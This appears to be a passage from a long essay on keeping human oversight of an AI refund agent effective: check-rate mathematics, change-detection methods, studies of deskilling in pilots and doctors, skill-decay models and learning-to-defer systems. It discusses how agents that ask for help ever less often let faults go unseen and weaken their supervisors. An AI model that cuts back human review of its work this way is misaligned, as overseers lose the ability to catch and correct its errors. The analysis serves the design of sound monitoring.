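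Suppose the agent gets a fraction ε of its decisions wrong, and the clerk checks each decision at random with probability q. The probability that a decision is both wrong and checked is qε, so the clerk sees the first error after 1/(qε) decisions on average. With q = 1% and ε = 0.1%, that is 100,000 decisions, or 100 days at 1,000 tickets a day. The wait varies a lot, with a 50% chance of ending within 69,000 decisions and a 5% chance of lasting more than 300,000.

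By then the agent has made about 1/q errors, or 100 in this example, whatever the value of ε, just as it would after a sudden policy change. A rarer fault takes longer to find but does about as much damage in that time, as long as each error is equally bad. If the clerk recognises only half of the errors, both the wait and the damage double.

Now let the check rate change over time, and suppose that a fault begins at some ticket and never goes away. The expected number of times that a check catches it is ε times the sum of all the later check rates. The *Borel–Cantelli lemma*, a standard result in probability, shows why it matters whether this sum is finite:

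- If the chances of a series of events add up to a finite total, then only finitely many of the events happen. As with the 1/t² schedule, there is therefore a last check, and a fault that begins after it goes on for ever.
- If the total is infinite and the events are independent, then infinitely many of them happen. The clerk is therefore certain to catch the fault eventually.

Catching a fault can take a very long time. The table is for a fault that makes one decision in ten wrong. Each row after the first shows how many more tickets are needed for a 50% chance of catching it.

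| Chance of checking ticket t | Fault starts at ticket 1,000 | At ticket 1 million | At ticket 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (chance of ever catching it) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1/t | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 1/√t | 230 | 6,900 | 220,000 |
| Constant 1% | 690 | 690 | 690 |

With a rate of 1/t, the chance that a fault from ticket s is still undiscovered at ticket T is about (s/T)^ε, which falls so slowly that the average delay is infinite. If a fault affects only one decision in a thousand (ε = 0.001), the total number of tickets must grow by a factor of 2^1000, a 302-digit number, before the chance of discovery reaches 50%. The 1/√t schedule is far better, and early on it beats even the 1% rate, but its delay also grows without limit.

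Any check rate that goes to zero has this problem. Far enough into the run, the check rates over the next million tickets add up to almost nothing, so a fault that starts there will almost certainly last for more than a million tickets. The same argument works for any other number of tickets. A constant rate q keeps the average delay at 1/(qε) no matter when the fault starts. The rate can vary, but every stretch of some fixed length must contain at least some minimum expected number of checks.

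### Decisions that nobody samples

Finding one error shows that the agent can fail. To know how often it fails, the shop has to use the tickets it checked to estimate the error rate among those it didn't.

Say the shop handles 100,000 refunds, of which 10,000 are large. It checks 10% of the large refunds and finds 20 errors in 1,000. It checks 1% of the small ones and finds 9 errors in 900. To estimate the overall error rate, the shop weights each checked refund by 1/p, where p was its chance of selection. Each error in a large refund then counts as 10 errors and each error in a small one as 100, which gives 1,100 errors, or 1.1% of all refunds. Dividing the 29 errors found by the 1,900 checks would give 1.5%, which is too high because large refunds have a higher error rate and are over-represented in the sample.

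If p is zero, there is no weight to use. Suppose the shop never checks store credit decisions, which make up 5% of the total. The agent might get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the overall error rate is uncertain by five percentage points, however many other tickets the clerk reads. An agent that asks only when its confidence is low creates a much larger gap, because p is one for the tickets it doubts and zero for all the others. Randomly checking a small share of the tickets it is confident about makes the estimate possible again, and the agent can still ask its own questions.

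A very small p is nearly as bad as zero. With a rate of 1/t, a single error found at ticket one million counts as a million errors, so the estimate depends almost entirely on luck. Confirming a low error rate also takes many checks. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop needs to check about 3,000 randomly chosen tickets and find no errors. At a 1% check rate, that takes about 300,000 tickets.

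### Checking more after a bad result

Most agents make some errors even when working normally, so the shop needs to tell a new fault from a chance run of errors. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*, where the aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change without too many false alarms.

The classic method, *CUSUM*, keeps a running score. Suppose the agent normally errs on 1% of tickets and a fault would raise this to 5%. Each checked ticket changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that result with the fault divided by its probability without it. An error adds ln 5, or 1.61, and a correct decision subtracts 0.041, but the score never drops below zero. An alarm threshold of 6.9 guarantees that false alarms are at least 1,000 checks apart on average. Five errors within about thirty checks would trigger the alarm.

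CUSUM requires somebody to check every ticket. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) adapts it for cases where checks must be limited. This version lets the score fall below zero and skips all checks until it returns to zero. Each skipped ticket raises the score by a small fixed amount, so the pause is longer when stronger evidence that all is well has pushed the score lower.

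In the refund example, the score rises by 0.0004 per skipped ticket, so one correct decision pauses checking for 104 tickets. After an error, the clerk checks every ticket until about forty correct decisions bring the score back below zero or more errors set off the alarm. While the agent is healthy, the clerk checks about 1.6% of tickets. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the alarm comes after about 2,600 tickets on average. Ordinary CUSUM would need about 10,000 if the clerk checked the same 1.6% of tickets at random.

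Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that, as the permitted rate of false alarms goes to zero, their method's detection delay becomes as good as that of checking everything, for any fixed share of checks. Their worst-case guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can fall, which also limits how long a pause can last. So even a method designed to skip as many checks as it can needs a maximum gap between them.

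An earlier version, *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011), gives the detector a prior for how often changes happen. The detector tracks the probability that a change has already occurred. Because that probability rises while checking is paused, the detector can't become permanently certain that nothing has changed. Suppose each ticket has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a fault, and checking resumes when the probability of a fault reaches 20%. The longest possible pause is then about 22,000 tickets. The agents in the off-switch game had no such mechanism, and so had no reason to start asking again.

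In simulations, the detector made up to 70% fewer observations before the change while its delay rose by only 10%. But observing too rarely can cause long delays. In one set of simulations, where the change came after about 100 steps on average, the delay was 32 steps when the detector observed 35% of the time and 250 steps when it observed 0.33% of the time. At the lower rate, it made an average of only about a third of one observation before the change.

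These methods need a reasonable guess at the error rates before and after the fault, and they treat tickets as independent draws from one pool. A fault that affects only store credit barely changes the overall error rate, so a shop might keep a separate score for each kind of decision.

A shop could also combine cheap checks with expensive ones. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) gives the example of a security system with a motion sensor and a more accurate but costlier camera. Its algorithm switches to the cheap test when the evidence looks reassuring and back to the expensive one when it doesn't. It can limit the use of each test to any set level, and its detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from running the best test all the time. In the shop, a language model could grade most tickets and the clerk could read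 the rest. But the theory assumes that either test can reveal the change. A grader with the same outdated refund policy as the agent will approve every wrong decision based on that policy, however many tickets it reads.

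## What people lose when they are seldom asked

Every check in the previous section depends on a clerk who can recognise a wrong refund. The formulas treat that ability as fixed, but a clerk who rarely decides refunds may get worse at recognising wrong ones.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the first full statement of this problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about people who watch over automated factories and cockpits and have to take over when something goes wrong. Three of the mechanisms in that paper apply to the clerk:

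- Unused skill decays. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. People also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.
- Newcomers never acquire the skill. This kind of knowledge develops through use and through feedback on the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first automated plants had monitors who had once run the process by hand, but their successors would have no such experience.
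- Attention lapses when a system rarely fails. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 by Mackworth, which showed that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Later research on visual search added a fourth mechanism, the *low-prevalence effect*. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

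These mechanisms need different kinds of evidence. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the machine before and after they start using it. To show that people never gained the skill, researchers have to compare learners who had the machine with learners who didn't. Lapsed attention is a problem only during monitoring, and may end as soon as the person takes over. In the studies below, people nearly always did the task themselves, so none directly tests a clerk who answers an agent's questions.

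### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a flight simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still steer well without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to steer. They missed only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival, although just two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. They missed 12 of 96 assigned speeds and altitudes, compared with 5 of 96 with the autopilot, but chance could explain the difference.

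Navigation went much worse. Without the flight computer and its map, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing with no significant error. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all could still operate the old radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

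The researchers also introduced faulty instruments and disabled the warnings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. These pilots could notice an error, which is one part of oversight capacity, but often didn't know what to do next.

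Casner and colleagues had no test results from before the pilots moved to automated cockpits, so they can't prove that the pilots had once done better. They infer a loss from the pilots' thorough early training. In a 1971 study they cite, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' handling of the controls had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

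Steering does suffer somewhat without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, which supports the earlier point that recent practice matters more than total experience. This is compatible with the simulator results, because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed on average, whereas Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. Pilots weren't randomly assigned to long-haul work, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

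People may not notice this kind of loss in themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline licence, yet they believed they were still highly skilled. A shop therefore shouldn't rely on a clerk's own view of whether they are still in practice.

Deciding a refund is more like navigating than steering, because the clerk has to remember the steps of a policy, keep track of which ones apply and recognise an odd case. The skills that faded in the pilots are therefore the kind the clerk needs. But the clerk's rustiness should do less damage, since the clerk has a single ticket and time to look up the rules, while the pilots had to manage a moving aircraft.

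*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 1,344 results from 457 reports, is the best general source on how fast skills decline. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when tested on accuracy, and after about 13 months when tested on speed. The tasks all had a physical component, so the figures don't directly cover paperwork. Most clerks also have years of experience, which may slow the loss.

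Even so, a decaying design can produce gaps much longer than 6.5 months. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 tickets a day, the agent asks at the 1/t rate, and the clerk decides no other refunds. After the agent's first 6.5 months, there is an even chance that the clerk will wait at least another 6.5 months for the next question. With a constant 2% rate, the clerk would decide about 20 tickets every day.

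### Doctors who work with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared 1,443 unaided examinations, some from the three months before AI was introduced and the rest from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

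Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in a prospective trial with 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a less well-tested measure than the adenoma rate.

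| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, later | Odds ratio, later vs before (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. All three ratios adjust for differences between doctors, and the Polish one also adjusts for the patients' age and sex. The ratio for the less experienced Norwegian doctors shows almost no improvement, even though their rate was higher later, because the doctors who did most of the later examinations had found more polyps from the start.

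There are several possible explanations for the Polish result besides lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, listed some in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The centres may have changed other routines at the same time. Three months is also a very short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the extra examinations to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They accept that this could have affected the result.

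The fall was also much larger among the five women doctors, who went from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, who went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that chance could explain. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their starting rate was unusually high, so some of the fall may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two centres with the highest starting rates. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

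Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors who get reliable alerts spend less effort on scanning each image and more on other parts of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, and the study can't distinguish this lapse in attention from lost skill. In their reply to the letters, they describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

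Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it by the time of the last test. If both results are right, the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

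A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one centre for three years while half of its examination rooms used AI. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI didn't decline. Ordinary learning over that time could hide a small loss, and the study wasn't randomised, but it ran twelve times as long as the Polish study's period with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

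So the evidence that experienced doctors lose this skill within months is weak. That is little reassurance to a shop with a low query rate, because the doctors kept practising. In Poland they did 47% of their examinations without AI in the later period, and even with AI on, they had to guide the camera and inspect the bowel themselves. A clerk who decides 2% of refunds and never sees the rest gets far less practice than any of these doctors.

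### People who learn with the machine

A clerk hired after the agent has taken over the work has no skill to lose. Several recent experiments test how well people learn a task when AI help is available, but none lasts long enough to show how someone learns a job.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 adults to solve logic puzzles without AI or with one of two versions of AI help. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues, and earned one point for each solved puzzle. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one version and 0.18 in the other. All participants also worked without help before and after this stage.

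The rate of correctly placed objects rose by 1.95 a minute in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order fits the idea that help interferes with learning, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the final test, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI. The comparison probably understates the effect of using help, because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for it never did.

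Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once the analysis controlled for this and for initial ability. People chose how long to try, so the result may partly reflect motivation. But it fits with other findings. Wu and colleagues report that Shen and Tamkin (2026) found weaker conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging among programmers who had AI help, except among those who stayed mentally engaged. Reading and debugging are much of what a person does when supervising a coding agent, so this is perhaps the closest match to oversight. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Bastani and colleagues that found that AI without guardrails harmed learning in high-school mathematics.

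*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in such experiments, AI help often improves the work at hand while later unaided performance stays flat or falls, depending heavily on how people use the system. It adds that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. One difficulty is that good work done with AI is weak evidence of the person's own skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked their practice records to contests that ban AI. The results suggest that these contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. The study is observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

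Some learners do well with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports that those who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies. The less experienced Norwegians didn't get worse either. But a trainee who works with AI still performs the whole examination and can compare the alerts with the screen image.

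A new clerk could be in a much worse position. If the agent sends only the tickets it is unsure about, the clerk sees mostly odd cases. The clerk might become good at handling tickets about hospital stays and damaged wardrobes without learning what a normal refund looks like, and would then be unlikely to notice if the agent started getting ordinary refunds wrong.

### Attention and rare errors

Casner and colleagues also measured attention by asking the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. This estimate is rough because the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation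 doesn't establish cause. Daydreaming while the autopilot flies may erode pilots' skills, or pilots who daydream may be less careful in general.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, described earlier, were closer to the clerk's position because they were reviewing an agent's actions. Their refusal rate fell within a single session, far too quickly for them to have lost any skill.

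AI can also direct people's attention to the wrong things. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors there found invasive cancers more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. An agent that always highlights a claim's price and date could similarly distract a clerk who should be reading the customer's message.

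The low-prevalence effect would make the clerk miss a larger share of the agent's errors even if the clerk stayed fully attentive and lost no skill. In a simple model, each of the agent's decisions looks more or less suspicious to the clerk. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. Suppose the clerk would judge 89% of decisions correctly if half of them were wrong, which corresponds to two normal distributions of suspiciousness with means 2.5 standard deviations apart. When errors are rare, most decisions that look slightly suspicious are correct. A clerk who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore object only to very suspicious ones, and will let a larger share of errors through.

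In the previous section's example, 24% of the tickets the agent asked about were wrong, compared with 0.8% of those it was confident about. In the model, the clerk would miss about 22% of the errors among the tickets the agent asked about, but 74% of those among the confident ones. Random checks on the confident tickets would then take about four times as long to find an error as the earlier formula predicts. If the clerk considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of errors missed among the confident tickets falls from 74% to about 40%.

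These figures depend on the assumptions, but under any of them, a reviewer finds it harder to catch the agent's remaining mistakes as the agent improves. This applies mainly to a clerk who looks at the agent's proposal and decides whether to object. A clerk who decides the ticket without seeing the proposal is choosing between paying and refusing, and in most shops neither is rare. Anyone can then compare the clerk's decision with the agent's.

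### Skills that come back or stop mattering

A clerk who has lost some skill may recover it quickly. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they may relearn during the test itself. If refund skills come back within a few dozen tickets, a rusty clerk could take over the whole queue after a breakdown and be back to normal by the afternoon. But this wouldn't help much with one random check a month, because each check would reach a clerk who was still out of practice, and a single ticket wouldn't be enough to restore the skill.

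Some skills also become unnecessary. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots, and argue that losing skills is unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent, faulty or misleading. That seems right, but it can be hard to know in advance which abilities those are. None of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study practised navigating by radio alone, and none needed to on a normal flight. In the shop, the clerk can safely forget how to work out a partial refund by hand. Knowing when a customer deserves an exception matters more, because in those cases the agent may give a wrong answer that sounds certain.

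Which of these studies apply depends on how the clerk answers. A clerk who works out each answer from the original ticket is practising the skill, as a doctor does in an unaided examination. A clerk who only approves or rejects proposed answers is closer to Bainbridge's plant monitor, and may handle hundreds of tickets without working out an answer to any of them.

Even a clerk who has kept their skills can lack recent knowledge. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A clerk who gets one ticket a week may not know that the last delivery of lamps arrived broken, or that the customer on the ticket has made four claims since Monday.

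Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training the people who oversee them. Designers of systems that ask for help less over time, by contrast, expect a more reliable agent to need less from its supervisor.

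## How much practice a supervisor needs

A shop that wants its clerk to stay able to judge refunds has to decide how many tickets to leave to the clerk. The studies of pilots and doctors suggest that people can lose skills, but they don't establish how much practice would have prevented the loss. Three mathematical models from 2026 give widely different answers.

### What a fixed share of practice preserves

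*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, by Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi, measures skill on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, a person does the task perfectly. At 0, the person is at a default level, such as that of someone who never learned the job. The person does a share f of the tasks alone and leaves the rest to an AI. Practice pulls skill towards 1, in proportion to f and to the distance still to go. Delegation pulls it towards 0, in proportion to 1 − f and to the skill that is left to lose. If k is the strength of the downward pull relative to the upward one, skill s settles where f(1 − s) = k(1 − f)s, which gives

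s = f / (f + k(1 − f))

To stay at half skill, a clerk must decide k tickets for every one the agent decides. That means two for every one when k = 2, and one for every ten when k = 0.1. The table shows where the clerk's skill settles.

| Share of tasks practised | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

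Practising on 5% of tasks therefore preserves about a third of full skill if k is 0.1 and almost none if k is 2. To keep their skill at 0.8, the clerk would need to practise on 29% of tasks if k is 0.1 and 89% if k is 2. Practising on 2% of tasks would be enough only if k were about 0.005 or less.

Hardly anyone has measured k. Huang and Vishnoi use k = 2 in their figures but don't present it as realistic. They also show how to estimate k from records of delegation and skill. Their example gives 2.38, but they made up the data to illustrate the method.

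The share f is also different from the agent's query rate. Suppose a clerk can decide 100 tickets a day and the agent handles 1,000. A 2% floor produces 20 questions a day. If one clerk answers them all, that is a fifth of the clerk's old workload, and skill settles at 0.11 with k = 2 or 0.71 with k = 0.1. If ten clerks share the questions, each practises on 2% of their old workload, and skill settles at 0.01 or 0.17. A shop with a low floor may do better to have one or two clerks answer all the questions than to divide them among the whole staff.

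### When reliance follows performance

People tend to hand over more work to a machine that does it better than they do, so Huang and Vishnoi also let the delegated share change. The share grows while the AI's expected loss is lower than the person's and shrinks while it is higher, where the loss is (1 − skill)².

There are then two stable outcomes. Either the person reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or loses all skill and delegates everything. The outcome depends on the person's starting skill and reliance, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve separates the two groups of starting points.

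In one example, k = 2, the AI has a skill of 0.5, and reliance adjusts at the speed used in the paper's figures. If a person starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks, their skill rises to about 0.43, then declines towards zero as they rely more on the AI. If the same person starts by delegating 15%, they overtake the AI, delegate less and less, and end with full skill. Starting at 30% gives better work at first, with an average loss of 0.33 compared with 0.36 without AI. But the loss eventually settles at 0.25, the AI's own level, while a person without AI would keep improving towards zero loss.

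A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. With k = 2, a person with a skill of 0.5 who uses an equally good AI ends up with no skill if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If the AI has a skill of 0.8 instead, that limit falls to 11% or less. The better AI stays ahead of the person for longer, so reliance has more time to grow, and the person practises less and catches up more slowly. With k = 0.1, the limits are 91% and at most 71%, so the danger also depends heavily on k.

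In the model, anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect and so overtakes any AI. Most clerks never become perfect. If a practised clerk still gets at least 2% of tickets wrong and the agent gets fewer wrong, full delegation permanently gives the shop better refund decisions. The clerk's lost skill then matters only for overseeing the agent, which the model doesn't include.

In the shop, an agent that asks the clerk for help less often as it outperforms the clerk creates the same feedback, even though the clerk doesn't usually choose how much to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi study three ways to weaken this feedback: reducing reliance on the AI faster after evidence against it, adding a cost to each delegated task, and penalising AI-generated work when someone detects it. Each shrinks the set of starting points that lead to low skill.

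A floor instead limits how far delegation can go, so skill can't settle below the level in the table. If that level is higher than the AI's skill, the low-skill outcome disappears, because even a person who practises only the minimum eventually outperforms the AI and takes work back. With k = 0.1, a 20% floor removes that outcome when the AI's skill is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8.

A clerk might also learn by studying the agent's decisions. Adding this to the model raises the low-skill outcome above zero. For example, a clerk who delegates everything settles at a skill of 0.27 when k is 2, the agent's skill is 0.8, and studying is as effective as practice. Studying also pulls a clerk who is better than the agent down towards the agent's level.

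### Two models with different assumptions

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are more pessimistic. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, learning slows at low skill but forgetting slows even more, so the two always balance somewhere above zero. In Park and colleagues' equations, both slow at the same rate. If forgetting is faster than learning at low skill, it stays faster all the way down, and only a small allowance for relearning keeps skill from reaching zero. A fixed practice share below k/(1 + k), which is 23% when k = 0.3, therefore preserves almost no skill. At that value of k, someone who practises on 20% of tasks settles at a skill level of 0.04, compared with 0.45 in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Recovery is also extremely slow, because a person with almost no skill learns almost nothing from practice.

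The value 0.3 comes from Park and colleagues' estimates, the only ones in the three models that use real data on both learning and forgetting. They fitted their equation to 102 national mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They treated each country's rate of internet use as the share of thinking that people delegate. This gave a learning rate of 0.013 and a forgetting rate of 0.004. The uncertainty in the learning rate alone means k could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Park and colleagues accept that such data can't establish that technology caused the decline in scores. A country's mathematics results are also a poor guide to how quickly one refund clerk learns and forgets.

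They also estimated forgetting rates for four skills, each from a single result. A curve with one adjustable number can pass through any single point, so these fits don't test the model. One of the four results is the fall in detection rates among Polish colonoscopists, which may not reflect lost skill. The formula for these rates also leaves out practice, even though those doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI.

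In simulations of 100 people, Park and colleagues found that skill collapses once the AI's ability passes about 85% of an expert's. Average skill is above 0.80 when the AI is at 80%, 0.59 when it is at 85%, and 0.16 when it is at 90%. With the AI at 90%, making people do 20% of tasks without it raises average skill to 0.31, still less than a third of full skill, and 40% raises it to 0.53. The drop is sharp because random variation in the simulation pushes some people over the boundary between keeping their skill and losing it. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. By their measure, which uses benchmark scores, leading models had clearly passed the threshold by 2024, so the hypothesis should be testable.

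Delegation can free people to build other skills. Park and colleagues tested this objection with a two-skill version. If people put all the time they save on one skill into the other, their average skill rises modestly, but only while the AI can't do the other task as well.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, ask instead why anyone would choose a path that destroys skill. Their equation for skill leads to the same formula as Huang and Vishnoi's with k = 1, so someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half of their potential. In their model, a decision-maker, such as a manager, chooses how much AI a worker uses. The manager knows exactly how this will affect the worker's skill and maximises total output, but gives less weight to later output.

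Suppose the AI is moderately useful and helps every worker equally. With the values from one of Caosun and Aral's figures, the manager's best choice is then to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output rises by 11% at first, then settles 1.6% below where it started. A manager who discounts the future three times as heavily uses twice as much AI, and output settles 6% below the start. Either choice can be reasonable for someone who mostly cares about the near future. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the manager is more short-sighted than the worker, or ignores what the skill is worth to the worker, and the worker ends up worse off than if nobody had adopted the AI. They check whether published experiments are consistent with the model but don't fit it to data.

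A manager who lowers an AI's query rate saves the clerk's time this quarter, but the harm from weaker oversight may appear only after the manager has moved on.

None of these models is good enough to choose a number with. A shop could get closer by giving its own clerks randomly chosen practice cases without the agent's help, more often to some clerks than to others, and following their scores for a year or so. Random choice is important because, as Huang and Vishnoi point out, people's results on tasks they chose to do alone don't show their general skill.

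### When the system has to judge the person

A system that can ask for help also needs some idea of how good the help is. In learning to defer, the basic rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's own best answer. Developers usually train such a system on past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer. The system learns to score each possible answer and the option of deferring, with deferring scoring higher on the kinds of case the person tends to get right. It then chooses the option with the highest score.

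Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of being right about a damaged lamp. It should ask the clerk if the clerk gets 95% of such tickets right, but decide alone if the clerk's accuracy falls to 85%. That is correct for this ticket, but a clerk whose accuracy falls then receives fewer questions and becomes even less accurate from lack of practice.

The standard method assumes that the person's accuracy never changes, but Mou and colleagues drop this assumption. Their system takes into account how far into a session the person is and whether the person's most recent answer was correct. Whether an answer was correct is available only for cases the system deferred, and only if somebody later establishes the right answer. After the system handles a case alone, it keeps the last result it received.

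When the agent stops deferring, its estimate of the person therefore stops changing. Suppose the clerk has a bad Monday and the agent's estimate of the clerk falls from 95% to 85%, so the agent stops asking about lamps. On Tuesday the clerk is back to normal, but the agent gets no new answers that could raise its estimate, so it doesn't start asking again. An estimate that is too low can therefore last indefinitely, whereas one that is too high is usually corrected because the agent keeps asking and sees the mistakes. Mou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest deferring occasionally just to get feedback.

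An agent that rarely asks for help because it is confident in itself can also keep overestimating the clerk. The clerk loses skill over a year while the agent's record still shows 95% reliability, so the agent hands a real emergency to someone who can no longer handle it.

Mou and colleagues' experiments give only limited evidence that feedback can prevent such errors. In one test, the system classified sequences of 50 images with a simulated expert, whose accuracy was modeled on one of three real annotators. It beat the standard method by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Most of this gain came from the typical pattern of accuracy over a session, which the system had learned in training. Without any feedback, the gains were still 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy briefly dropped by 15 points without warning, but it still added only 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2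 points. A clerk's slow loss of skill over months would not follow a pattern learned from training sessions, so the agent would depend on feedback much more than in these tests.

Feedback also takes time to accumulate. The shop needs about 70 verified answers to have a 90% chance of noticing that a clerk's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Collecting them takes less than a week at 20 questions a day but 16 months at one a week, and by then the clerk's skill may have changed again.

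*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds regular exploration into the system. Experts can come and go, their accuracy can change, and the system learns only whether the option it chose was right. At step t, it picks an option at random with probability t^(−1/3). If the options are to pay a refund, refuse it or ask the clerk, a third of these random choices go to the clerk. That is about 5,000 of the first million tickets, but the rate falls to one ticket in 300 by the millionth and one in 3,000 by the billionth. The rest would pay or refuse refunds at random, which no shop would accept, so a real system would explore only by asking the clerk.

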